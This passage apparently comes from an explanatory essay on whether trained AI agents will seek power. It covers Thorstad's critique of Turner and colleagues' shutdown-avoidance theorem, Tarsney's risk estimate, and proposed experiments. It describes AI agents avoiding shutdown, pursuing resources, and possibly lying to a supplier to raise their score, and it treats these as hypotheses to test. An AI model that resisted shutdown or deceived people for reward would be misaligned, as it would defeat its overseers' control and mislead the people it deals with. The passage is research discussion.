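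Thorstad also shows that the theorem's prediction can easily change with how a designer represents the environment. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, Turner and colleagues' argument implies that most goals favour avoiding it. If the designer replaces that state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep in different ways, the network offers more options than the rest of the world. The same argument then implies that most agents will go there and stay. Thorstad doubts that any sophisticated agent would be fooled. If he is right, counting options is a poor guide to how such an agent will behave.

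Experimenters could create the same illusion by accident. A simulated storeroom where boxes can be arranged in thousands of ways gives an agent many more reachable states than an empty one, even if none of the arrangements is useful.

Neither paper settles what goals trained agents will have. Tarsney leaves open whether those goals will resemble random draws, but points out that even a 50% chance of a superintelligent agent seeking power would be alarming. Thorstad objects that the evidence from Keys and Chests comes from a very simple system, and that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. GPT-4o rejected the strategy when Thorstad asked about it. This is some reason to expect fewer crude errors from language models, but a model can describe the right strategy when asked and still not follow it over a long task.

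Thorstad also points out that an agent's pursuit of a resource doesn't show how far it would go to get it, which experiments could test. An experimenter could keep the credit at zero, offer the agent a useful machine, and make acquiring it more harmful from run to run, either to the agent's own score or to someone else, for example if the agent can get the machine only by lying to a supplier. Paying 11 for a machine that will bring in 12 is ordinary business, but an agent that deceives a supplier to gain the same 1 shows how little weight it gives to anything but the score.
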